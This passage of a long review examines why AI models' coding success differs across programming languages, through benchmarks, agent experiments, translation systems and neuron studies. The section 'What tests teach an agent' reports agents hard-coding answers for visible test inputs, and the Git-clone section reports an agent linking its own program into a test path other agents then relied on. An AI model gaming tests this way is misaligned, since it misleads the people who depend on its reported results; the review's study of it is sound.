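and an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 13 points. In the CodeLlama experiment, a copy in the same language was worth 22 to 33 points more than a copy in C, so 100 problems per group would be enough for an effect of that size. A single copy in a large body of training data probably has a much smaller effect. Detecting a difference of 4 points would take about 1,000 problems per group.

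## Agents that build the same program in many languages

In most of the tests so far, the model wrote one short program and never ran it. Coding agents, like programmers, compile their code, read the error messages and try again. If the gap between languages consists mostly of mistakes that a compiler or a test would expose, an agent should be able to close much of it.

Feedback could also separate two explanations that a pass rate alone cannot. Take again two models that each solve 76% of a set of problems in Python and 48% in a rarer language, one because it makes slips in writing the rarer language and the other because it misses methods there. Now let both models run and repair their programs, and assume that each round removes half of the remaining slips but never supplies a missing method. After three rounds the results would be:

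| Model | Python | Rarer language | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either model, no feedback | 76% | 48% | 28 points |
| Model that makes slips, three rounds | 79.5% | 76% | 3.5 points |
| Model that misses methods, three rounds | 79.5% | 50.2% | 29.3 points |

In practice, a failed test can lead a model to look for a better method as well as to correct its use of the language. Still, if a gap between languages closes quickly with feedback, the model probably had trouble writing the weaker language.

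### Retries on the same puzzles

Advent of Code is a set of programming puzzles released every December. A blog post, *aoc 2025 llm benchmark recap*, compares several models on the same 2025 puzzles in 12 languages. A model that failed could try again, but it was removed from the test if it stopped making progress.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 needed no retries in any of the 12 languages. GPT-5.3 Codex needed retries for three puzzle parts in Elm and one in F#, and was removed from the test in Elixir and ReScript for repeating itself without making progress. Kimi K2.5 did not finish in OCaml.

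Feedback closed the gap most clearly in Elm, which ranked low for puzzle parts that every model solved on the first try, yet had a completion rate of 10 out of 10. In Elixir and ReScript, retries did not keep GPT-5.3 Codex from being ejected, though a single ejection could be bad luck. OCaml and ReScript had the fewest parts that every model solved on the first try, which the post attributes to unfamiliar tools and idioms rather than harder puzzles.

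*Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming* found that strong agents working in unfamiliar languages often wrote a program to generate the code instead of writing it directly. When the researchers forbade this, performance dropped sharply.

The researchers then tried to pass the strategy on to weaker agents. Written advice made little difference. Python helper code for building generators, derived from Claude Opus's work, sharply improved the results of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini on the same problems, but Claude Haiku 4.5 still scored low. The code contained no solved problems or test answers. Running the interpreter more often improved the stronger agents' results but barely changed those of the weaker agents.

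This fits the earlier results in Cangjie, where GPT-5 gained from working as an agent while Kimi-K2 did better with a single prompt that contained the grammar. It also makes scores harder to interpret, since an agent that writes Python to produce its answer in another language may score well in that language mostly because it is good at Python.

### One database in twenty languages

OpenAI's *Advancing coding in low‑resource programming languages*, published on October 19, 2026, reports on a much larger task than a puzzle. In its test, MultiLangBench, a model has to write a database engine from scratch in each of 20 languages. The engine must be compatible with SQLite, a compact database program built into many applications, so the task is the same in every language.

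The score is the average share of tests that the finished database passes, so a half-working database earns partial credit. That makes it a different measure from pass@1. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 26.8%, GPT-6 Astra 87.4% and GPT-6.1 Sol 87.0%. Miranda (2026), in *ChatGPT ya programa en COBOL*, gives scores for some of the older languages:

| Language | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
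| Average of 20 languages | 26.8% | 87.4% | 60.6 points |
| Fortran | 21.4% | 83.5% | 62.1 points |
| COBOL | 10.9% | 72.1% | 61.2 points |

GPT-6 Astra also scored close to 90% in Visual Basic, which leaves a gap of about 18 points between Visual Basic and COBOL.

GPT-6 Astra passed far more tests in COBOL than GPT-5.6 Sol did, but its average across languages rose about as much. COBOL trailed the average by 15.9 points with GPT-5.6 Sol and by 15.3 with GPT-6 Astra. With both models, the odds of passing a test in COBOL were roughly a third of the average odds. Measured by failures, though, COBOL fell further behind. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 1.2 times as many tests in COBOL as on average, and GPT-6 Astra failed 2.2 times as many.

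So the two models differ mainly in how well they build a large program in any of these languages. OpenAI attributes the improvement to advances in its latest models, and Miranda reports that the company trained them to write and migrate code in languages such as COBOL and Fortran. Neither account distinguishes the effect of extra text in pre-training from that of practice in post-training. If special training had helped COBOL in particular, COBOL should have gained clearly more than the average language, but its gain was only 0.6 points larger. Either special training in all 20 languages or a general improvement in building software would produce the pattern in the table.

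One task, however large, is also a narrow basis for ranking languages. A database engine spends much of its time arranging bytes in files, while COBOL was designed for business records. Some parts of an engine, such as the code that reads a query, affect nearly everything else, so one fault there can fail many tests. The 28% of tests that GPT-6 Astra failed in COBOL could therefore come from many small weaknesses or from a few faults. And because SQLite's source code is public, a model may already know how the original works before it writes code in any language.

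In OpenAI's other test of old languages, which ran in the opposite direction, GPT-6.1 Sol had to move existing COBOL applications into C++, Java, Kotlin, Python or Rust. A migration counted as a success only if the new program passed every hidden test with byte-identical output. Miranda reports a success rate of 86.6% at low reasoning effort and 97.9% when the model could work longer. This improvement is what one would expect if most of the failures at low effort were mistakes the model could find by checking its work.

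### A decompressor and a document converter

In August 2026 a software engineer published informal notes on two experiments that also gave agents the same large job in many languages. The experiments used OpenAI's coding program Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, at medium effort and at "ultra", the highest setting.

The engineer wanted to check a popular claim that dynamically typed languages suit language models better because their programs are shorter. An often-cited comparison had found that C needed 2.6 times as many tokens as Clojure, a compact language that runs on the Java virtual machine. But the tasks in that comparison were so small that the average Clojure solution took 109 tokens, and most of a program that short is code for reading input and printing an answer.

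In the first experiment, the agents wrote a decoder for Zstandard (zstd), a widely used compression format. They received the official specification and its list of corrections, but they had no internet access and did not see the 34 tests. The engineer collected 40 decoders per language at each effort level.

At medium effort, agents were more accurate and cheaper in the popular dynamic languages, as a group, than in the static ones. At ultra effort, a couple of static languages did best, but neither group was better overall. Agents tended to write more correct decoders at lower cost in more popular languages, but the correlation was weak to moderate. They did badly in assembly and the more obscure languages.

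Ultra's scores clustered near the top of the scale, which leaves little room for a gap between languages. It averaged only 26.8% on OpenAI's database task, so its success in a given language depends heavily on the size of the job.

### A byte that Clojure refuses

Clojure did poorly on the decoder, and the cause was mostly one function. A byte holds eight bits. A compressed file treats it as a number from 0 to 255, but Java's bytes, which Clojure uses, run from −128 to 127. Clojure's ordinary conversion rejects any number outside that range:

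```clojure
(byte 200)            ; stops with an error
(unchecked-byte 200)  ; gives -56, the same eight bits
```

At medium effort, 36 of the 40 Clojure decoders failed tests because they used the conversion that rejects values from 128 to 255. At ultra effort, 5 of 40 failed for this reason. The drop from 90% to 12.5% is very unlikely to be due to chance.

This resembles the C++ factorial program that overflows at 21!. The method is right, and the model only has to remember how the language stores numbers. An agent that ran its decoder on a file with a byte above 127 would see the error immediately. The extra effort probably helped because the agents tested their decoders more thoroughly, although the notes do not show how each agent found the error. Fixing it still takes time and tokens that a Python programmer would not need, so some of the gap between languages appears there instead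 of in the score.

In the second experiment, agents rebuilt Pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats. This time they could see a set of tests, and the engineer scored the results on other, hidden tests. Clojure did much better than in the first experiment, largely because the job does not require the byte conversion that had spoiled the decoders. Ranking the languages on the decoder alone would have made one misused function look like a general weakness in Clojure.

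As before, agents did about equally well in static and dynamic languages, and somewhat better in popular languages than in less popular ones. They fell even further behind in assembly, as a human programmer would.

The original Pandoc is written in Haskell and its source code is public, so an agent that remembered the source should have had an advantage in Haskell. The engineer saw no sign that Haskell was an especially good choice on either task, which does not suggest that near-copies explain the results. However, this is a single case, and the model may not have remembered much of a program that large.

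### What tests teach an agent

Feedback from tests improves only what the tests check. On the Pandoc task, some agents recognized the inputs of the visible tests and wrote code that printed the expected answers. Several passed every visible test with programs that were useless for anything else. When the engineer told the agents that hidden tests would decide the score, their results fell on the visible tests and rose on the hidden ones.

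The hidden tests also missed memory errors, such as reading beyond the end of a table. A brief check found such errors in every C version of Pandoc and in all but one of the C++ versions. One C program could read outside its memory when a LaTeX table broke off in the middle. Rust's compiler prevents most errors of this kind, so the test scores overstate how well C and C++ did compared with Rust. The engineer expected that fixing the errors would make the C and C++ versions cost much more than the Rust version.

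A task can also be too hard to show any difference between languages. In a third experiment, the agents had to implement the board game Guards of Atlantis 2, whose printed rules are ambiguous and sometimes misleading. They scored about zero in every language. Those scores can't show whether the languages are equal, and neither could scores from a task that every agent solves.

The engineer acknowledged weaknesses in the experiments and warned against drawing conclusions about any single language from two tasks. The hard part was setting up a fair test in many languages. AI agents prepared the tests, and the engineer had them fix more than 100 faults in the set-up, counting a fault once for each language it affected. Agents working in Rust lacked the usual formatting and checking tools, those working in Haskell were told not to use a standard library for handling bytes, and the Zig compiler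 was an old version. In the assembly condition, agents wrote the decoder in C and let a compiler produce the assembly, which made assembly look about as easy as other languages until the engineer stopped this.

Each of these faults would have looked like a language gap in the scores, and the engineer expected that more remained.

### How a missing file made Rust look hard

In another public comparison, agents built the same program, a miniature of the version-control tool Git, in various languages over 600 runs. Nearly every program passed, and the only failures were in Rust and Haskell. The comparison's creator suggested that difficult features, such as Rust's strict rules about which part of a program may use a piece of memory, might make extra work for the AI.

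The engineer who ran the zstd experiment examined the test scripts and found a simpler cause. The agents' programs were one folder above where the tests ran, but one test looked two folders up, where there was no program. The early programs, including the Rust ones, therefore failed.

The first agent to work in Go got rid of the failure by creating a link in that place to its own program. The test then ran this Go program for every later agent, whatever language that agent had used. Those agents passed because the Go program was correct. The Rust programs passed every test when the engineer rescored them by running each agent's own program.

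Other tests in the comparison were also weak. At least one passed regardless of the result of its main check. The agents could read the tests and alter the folders around them. Many agents passed even though they left out large parts of the specification.

The order in which the languages ran was enough to produce the Rust result. A paired significance test would not have caught the fault, because the Rust programs did fail the software test in question more often. Comparing the failed programs with the tests they failed revealed the cause.

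### Different programs for different languages

Some well-known tests of coding agents do not give the same task in every language. SWE-bench, the standard test of whether agents can fix reported problems in real software, has 500 GitHub issues from 17 Python projects. A newer version adds issues from projects in other languages. Its developer warns that existing agent software often relies on tools made for Python, so an agent may do worse in other languages for that reason. The issues from Java projects are also different problems from the Python ones.

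SWE-Compass (November 2025) also uses different tasks for each language, taken from real changes to GitHub projects in ten languages. Some of the variation in its results between languages therefore comes from some projects being harder to work on. Results varied less between languages for stronger systems than for weaker ones. Every system attempted the same tasks, so the narrower spread suggests that stronger systems have less trouble with the languages, the harder projects, or both.

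*ProgramBench* needs more care because it involves two languages, that of the original program and that of the copy. The agent receives a working program and its documentation, but not the source code. It can run the program to see what it does, and then writes its own version in any language. The 200 programs are mostly in Rust, Go, C and C++, and hidden tests, typically 770 per program, compare the copy's behavior with the original's. In May 2026, none of nine models fully rebuilt any program, and the best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests for 3% of the programs.

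Median scores were lower when the original program was in C or C++. Models did not have to use those languages, so the lower scores do not mean that they write them badly. The original programs also differ between languages, and old, large C programs are hard to imitate in any language. The C programs include some of the largest in the set, such as the video tool FFmpeg, with about 486,000 lines of code, and the PHP interpreter, with about 278,000. The median program has 8,635 lines.

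In a separate run on the same programs, *ProgramBench* did vary the language of the copy. The researchers forbade each model to use the original program's language, so that it could not simply reproduce source code from its training data. Scores fell noticeably for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6, but all three GPT models improved by 4.2%, and the other models hardly changed. If the scores had come mainly from reproducing such code, they should have fallen for every model.

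Besides blocking copying, the restriction changed which languages the models chose, and Python's share of the runs rose from 36% to 51%. The researchers suggest that the models cannot reliably tell which language suits a task or their own abilities, and that some did better once the rule made them switch from their first choice.

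## Whether a solution carries over from one language to another

A model that does better after switching languages might be able to translate its solution back into the language where it failed. Several groups have tried this, and others have described the method to models in words before asking for code. These experiments can show which part of the task a model could not do alone.

### Solving the problem in a stronger language first

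Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategies for Bridging Programming Language Gaps in Code Generation*, describe XL-CoGen, a system they first released in September 2025. It handles a problem in up to three stages:

1. The model writes the code that will run the tests in the target language, reasons about what the function should do, and writes a solution. If a test fails, the model decides whether the fault lies in the solution or in the testing code, and repairs the testing code if necessary.
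2. If the solution itself is at fault, the model solves the problem in an intermediate language instead. Once that program passes every test, the model translates it into the target language. It tries up to three intermediate languages.
3. If no translation passes, the model takes the program that came closest, diagnoses the failure and patches the code, up to three times.

Python might seem the obvious intermediate language, but CodeGeeX's translation scores showed that knowing a language well does not guarantee good translations out of it. XL-CoGen therefore ranks each candidate language i for a target language t by

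M(i, t) = R(i)^α × T(i → t)^β

where R is the model's pass rate in the candidate language, T is the share of its translations from i to t that work, and α and β set the weight of each. With both weights at 1, a language with a pass rate of 90% and a translation rate of 60% scores 0.54. One with 80% and 75% scores 0.60 and ranks higher. To estimate T, the team had models translate 50 problems between 16 languages. For many targets, the best source was not Python.

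They tested three models on 427 MBPP problems and 228 LeetCode problems. On MBPP, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 67.7% after the first stage to 93.9% after all three in Erlang, a language that Ericsson developed for telephone networks. In Python it went from 88.8% to 99.5%, so the gap shrank from 21.1 points to 5.6. The LeetCode problems were harder:

| Model and language | First stage | With translation | All three stages | Share of failures that translation rescued |
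|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, Python | 68.4% | 80.3% | 82.9% | 38% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, Erlang | 23.7% | 37.7% | 47.4% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, Python | 73.2% | 85.1% | 88.2% | 44% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, Erlang | 43.4% | 68.4% | 72.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Python | 89.5% | 94.7% | 96.0% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Erlang | 51.8% | 78.1% | 82.9% | 55% |

The two weaker models struggled with Erlang in different ways. On at least 30% of the problems, DeepSeek-V3.2 succeeded in Python but failed in Erlang. Translation recovered 25 points, so it could usually produce an Erlang version once it had a working program. GPT-4.1 mini succeeded in Python but failed in Erlang on at least 45% of the problems, and translation recovered only 14 points. Apparently, it often could not write the Erlang program even when it had a correct one to translate.

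Yet translation also fixed 38% to 50% of the failures in Python, which these models already handled well, so much of the gain may come from the extra attempts. XL-CoGen can submit up to seven programs in the target language and stops when one passes the same tests that produce its score, which makes the result closer to pass@k than to pass@1. It also ran at a temperature of 0, so a second attempt in the same language would look much like the first, while translating from Kotlin gives a different program.

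The closest thing to a control is a version of the system that only repairs and does not translate. With DeepSeek-V3.2 on LeetCode, translation beat repair by 5.3 points in Python, 3.5 in Erlang and 9.6 in OCaml. On the easier MBPP problems, repair was usually better. Moumoula and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare translation with an equal budget of fresh attempts in the target language.

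More training in the weak language did not help in the one case tested. Further training GPT-4.1 mini on 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 Rust examples lowered its MBPP pass rate in Rust from 68.1% to 64.3%, 59.6% and 58.0%, respectively. Without this extra training, the model reached 77.0% using only XL-CoGen's first stage, before any translation, which suggests that some of its original Rust failures came from the testing code.

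### Five languages instead of five attempts

An older study does have the equal-budget comparison, on a different kind of task. Luo, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Python is Not Always the Best Choice*, had models answer reasoning questions by writing a program whose output is the answer. One question gives the date as the last day of the first quarter of 2008 and asks for the date a year earlier. A natural Python program subtracts 365 days:

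```python
from datetime import date, timedelta
print(date(2008, 3, 31) - timedelta(days=365))   # 2007-04-01
```

The answer is a day off, because 2008 was a leap year. Python's timedelta has no unit for years. JavaScript can change the year directly:

```javascript
const d = new Date(2008, 2, 31);
d.setFullYear(d.getFullYear() - 1);   // 31 March 2007
```

Python can do this too, so the language makes the mistake more likely but doesn't force it. ChatGPT answered 46.6% of questions about dates correctly in Python and 55.0% in each of R and JavaScript.

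No single language was best across the four models and five kinds of question. The amount of training code only partly predicted how the languages ranked. StarCoder's results in C++, Python and Java followed their shares of its training data, but it did unexpectedly well in R, which had a tiny share. DeepSeek Coder reasoned better in C++ than in Java, although it was trained on less C++.

The prompt mattered far more. The table shows the results of the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama on arithmetic word problems, with either no worked examples in the prompt or three.

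| Language | Correct, no examples | Correct, three examples | Runtime errors, no examples | Runtime errors, three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 52.7% | 65.1% | 17.3% | 2.7% |
| Java | 51.9% | 67.4% | 14.9% | 0.5% |
| R | 28.7% | 63.4% | 55.8% | 2.1% |
| C++ | 25.5% | 68.8% | 59.6% | 0.3% |
| JavaScript | 17.0% | 65.8% | 69.3% | 1.7% |

With three examples, the gap between the best and worst languages fell from 36 points to 5, and C++ moved from fourth place to first. Without examples, the model often repeated comments until it ran out of space, or explained its reasoning without writing any code. The examples also showed how to reason through such problems, but they did so in every language. A model that could not reason in JavaScript would be unlikely to catch up after seeing only three examples.

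Luo and colleagues then compared five programs in one language with one program in each of five languages, taking the most common answer in both cases. Averaged over the five kinds of question, the mixture of languages scored 77.4% with ChatGPT, while the best single language scored 73.9%. With Code Llama, the scores were 66.2% and 66.1%. Changing languages therefore improves on extra attempts in one language, but only slightly for some models. The low temperature of 0.4 also favored the mixture, since it made the five attempts in one language similar.

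### Writing down the idea before the code

A description in ordinary words isn't tied to any programming language, so it can convey the method without any code. Hadhoud and colleagues' contest study compared results with and without an expert's explanation. They also had each model write its own explanation first and then follow it. The table shows pass@1 in C++ for the 83 problems.

| Model | Problem only | Own explanation | Expert's explanation |
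|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.5% | 68.7% | 83.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.4% | 45.8% | 72.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 41.0% | 31.3% | 59.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 28.9% | 45.8% | 43.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 19.3% | 48.2% |
| Average of 19 models | 23.2% | 23.1% | 37.7% |
| Average, hardest third of problems | 8.0% | 6.5% | 16.5% |

Writing an explanation first made no difference on average, but it helped DeepSeek-R1 a great deal and hurt GPT-OSS-120B, probably because a model that commits to a bad plan then follows it. An experienced contestant checked 22 explanations by GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. Of the 15 with a correct method, 12 led to accepted programs, while none of the seven with a faulty method did.

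If the expert's explanation always conveys the method, the last column estimates how often a model can correctly code a method it has been given. Dividing the first column by the last then estimates how often the model finds a method on its own. By these estimates, GPT-5 finds a method 81% of the time and codes a known one correctly 83% of the time, compared with 35% and 48% for Claude Sonnet 4. These figures are rough because the problems a model can solve unaided are probably also easier for it to code.

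Making the same division for each programming language would show directly whether finding a method depends on the language. In Hadhoud and colleagues' comparison of Python with C++, C++ stayed ahead for nearly every model in all three conditions, so supplying the method did not remove the gap. A gap caused by contest time limits should remain, because an explanation of the method cannot make Python run faster. The comparison is weak evidence about languages such as Rust or Go, where speed is not the obstacle.

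A written method carries over from one model to another. Hadhoud and colleagues gave three models explanations written by five stronger models, and every pairing did at least as well as the coding model did with its own explanation. Models also sometimes failed to produce code in the requested language. Of 4,731 runs, 91 contained no usable C++, and in some of these the model had written a full solution in Python.

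### Judging whether two programs do the same thing

A model that understands a method independently of the language should recognize when a Java program and a Python program compute the same results. Sun, Uchôa and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence*, using contest submissions written in C++, Java and Python. They counted two accepted solutions to the same problem as equivalent, and an accepted and a rejected solution as different. Nine models judged 500 pairs of each of 15 types. The table shows average accuracy for three of the models.

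| Model | Equivalent, same language | Equivalent, two languages | Different, same language | Different, two languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o4-mini | 82.3% | 82.7% | 88.3% | 90.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 62.3% | 63.0% | 92.7% | 89.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 100% | 100% | 2.3% | 1.2% |

Mistral 7B called almost every pair of programs equivalent. For o4-mini, the best of the nine models, it made no difference whether the two programs were in the same language. Sun and colleagues expected cross-language pairs to require deeper reasoning, and they write in their introduction that the models' biases are most pronounced on these pairs, but o4-mini's results do not support this. The prompt included the problem statement, so a model could have checked each program for bugs separately without comparing the two.

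Problem difficulty mattered much more than language. From the easiest problems to the hardest, the share of equivalent pairs that o4-mini recognized fell from 83.0% to 54.2%, and the share of non-equivalent pairs it wrongly judged equivalent rose from 5.5% to 33.3%.

The model was also inconsistent: when Sun and colleagues asked it about each of 900 pairs three times, its answers disagreed for 162 pairs (18%). If it had the same chance p of giving its usual answer on every pair, three answers would disagree with probability 3p(1 − p), which is 18% when p is about 0.94. The disagreements probably cluster on hard pairs, though.

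The model was wrong at least two times out of three on 81 pairs: 35 of the 360 same-language pairs (9.7%) and 46 of the 540 two-language pairs (8.5%). It again did no worse when the pair crossed languages. Nine of the errors disappeared when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. In 17 more, the model's answer was defensible and the data set was at fault, mostly because the problem allowed several valid answers.

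That left 55 real errors. In 21, the model got the general approach right but missed a detail of how the code runs, such as how a variable changes inside a loop. In 11, it identified that the programs used similar algorithms but did not analyze them further. Another 11 came from mistakes about a language feature or built-in function, such as a binary search that may return any one of several equal elements. Most of the others came from gaps in mathematical or algorithmic knowledge, or from misreading a property that determined the answer. Only the errors about language features, a fifth of the total, had an obvious connection to programming languages.

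### What models share inside

Researchers can also look inside a model for a representation shared across languages. In *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, Yin, Gu and Shen (2025) studied the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the small units whose outputs a model combines. They scored each neuron for each language by multiplying the strength of its output by its influence on the model's prediction error. A neuron counted as specific to Go if its score for Go was at least 1.5 times its score for any other language. They then set those neurons to zero and measured pass@3 on HumanEval-X. As a control, they did the same with an equal number of randomly chosen neurons.

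| Neurons switched off in Llama-3.1-8B | Python | Go | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.3% | 34.8% | 40.9% |
| 315 specific to Go | 44.5% | 4.3% | 43.9% |
| 315 at random | 48.2% | 32.9% | 42.7% |
| 4,656 specific to Python | 7.9% | 26.8% | 9.2% |
| 4,656 at random | 37.8% | 31.1% | 37.2% |
| 12,087 shared by all languages | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 12,087 at random | 21.3% | 8.0% | 12.4% |

Removing 0.02% of the neurons destroyed the model's ability to write Go but did not affect its Python. The zero pass rates after removing the shared neurons are weaker evidence than they appear, because removing a similar number of neurons at random also cut pass rates by 54% to 77%. The languages are not neatly separate, since the Python neurons in Llama mattered nearly as much for JavaScript as for Python, though those in Qwen did not. However, with no neurons removed, Qwen scored 98.2% in JavaScript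 and 71% to 79% in the other four languages, which looks more like the result of a lenient JavaScript test than of unusual skill.

Yin and colleagues also compared a model's internal states when it reads the same function in two languages. The states were most alike in the middle layers, where a simple classifier had the most trouble identifying grammatical structure. The researchers think these layers represent the algorithm separately from its syntax. High similarity alone does not prove this, because a model may also represent unrelated programs in similar ways.

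*How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (Kargaran, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter measure. It compared 581 programs, each available in seven languages, and counted a match only if a program was closer to its own translation than to any other program. In two Llama models, about 90% matched just before the final layer. However, the translations generally share variable names and comments, so the models could have matched many of them without understanding the method. When a model was translating a Java loop into Rust, its intermediate layers also pointed to words such as "range" and "until", which aren't keywords in either language.

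Kargaran and colleagues had trouble finding neurons specific to C# or Java, which resemble several other languages. Their method of selecting neurons may be part of the reason. When Yin and colleagues used that method on Llama-3.1-8B, removing the supposed Python neurons lowered the Python score by only 7.7%. Removing the neurons found by Yin and colleagues' own method lowered it by 82.9%.

Taken at face value, the two studies are consistent with a model that uses the same store of ideas for every language and a small amount of separate machinery for each one. But they mostly examine how a model reads or translates existing programs, which doesn't show whether asking for Go makes it less likely to find the right method. Switching off a model's Go neurons can't show this either, because syntax errors alone would make it fail every Go problem, even if it had found the right method for each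 one.

### Does a mixed verdict show unreliable reasoning?

Zheng and colleagues took mixed results across languages as a sign of unreliable reasoning. The argument is that the method for a problem is the same in Python and in Go, and the model can write working Go for other problems, so if it had worked out the method, it would have passed in both. If it passed only in Python, its success there probably came from something else, such as a remembered solution.

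People can also solve a problem in one programming language and fail it in another. A programmer who knows Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor may leave an unused variable in a first Go program, and the compiler will reject it. That error doesn't show that the programmer can't reason about divisors. Similarly, a model's mixed results across languages don't show whether it failed to find the method or to write it in code.

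If the reply is right, the failures should be mistakes in using the language, and they should become less common when the model gets grammar rules, examples or error messages. Code Llama's runtime errors fit this prediction, as did GPT-5's failures in Cangjie once the prompt included a summary of the grammar. GPT-4.1 mini's Erlang results also fit, since giving the model a working program in another language often did not help.

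If the argument is right, the failed programs should have faulty methods, and supplying the correct method should fix them. DeepSeek-V3.2's results in Erlang fit this pattern better, although its extra attempts may explain part of the improvement. The 18 problems on which Phi-4's Python programs gave wrong answers after its C++ programs had passed also fit it better. StarCoderBase scored much higher on problems whose solutions were in its training data, which shows that success in Python can come partly from memory.

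The comparison with people has limits. Someone working in an unfamiliar language usually knows it is unfamiliar, looks things up and compiles the code before submitting it, while most of these tests give the model one attempt and no compiler. But unfamiliarity is a reasonable explanation for failures in Cangjie and perhaps Erlang, not in Java or C++, because large models have read far more code in those two languages than any programmer has. None of these studies measured how often people who can solve a problem in one language fail it in another, so nobody can say whether the models' gaps are unusually large. Contest sites could supply the data, because some contestants submit in more than one language.

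Although neither the programs nor the prompt had changed, o4-mini gave conflicting answers on 18% of the pairs. Unfamiliar syntax cannot explain this, so the conflict is evidence of unreliability whichever side of this argument is right.
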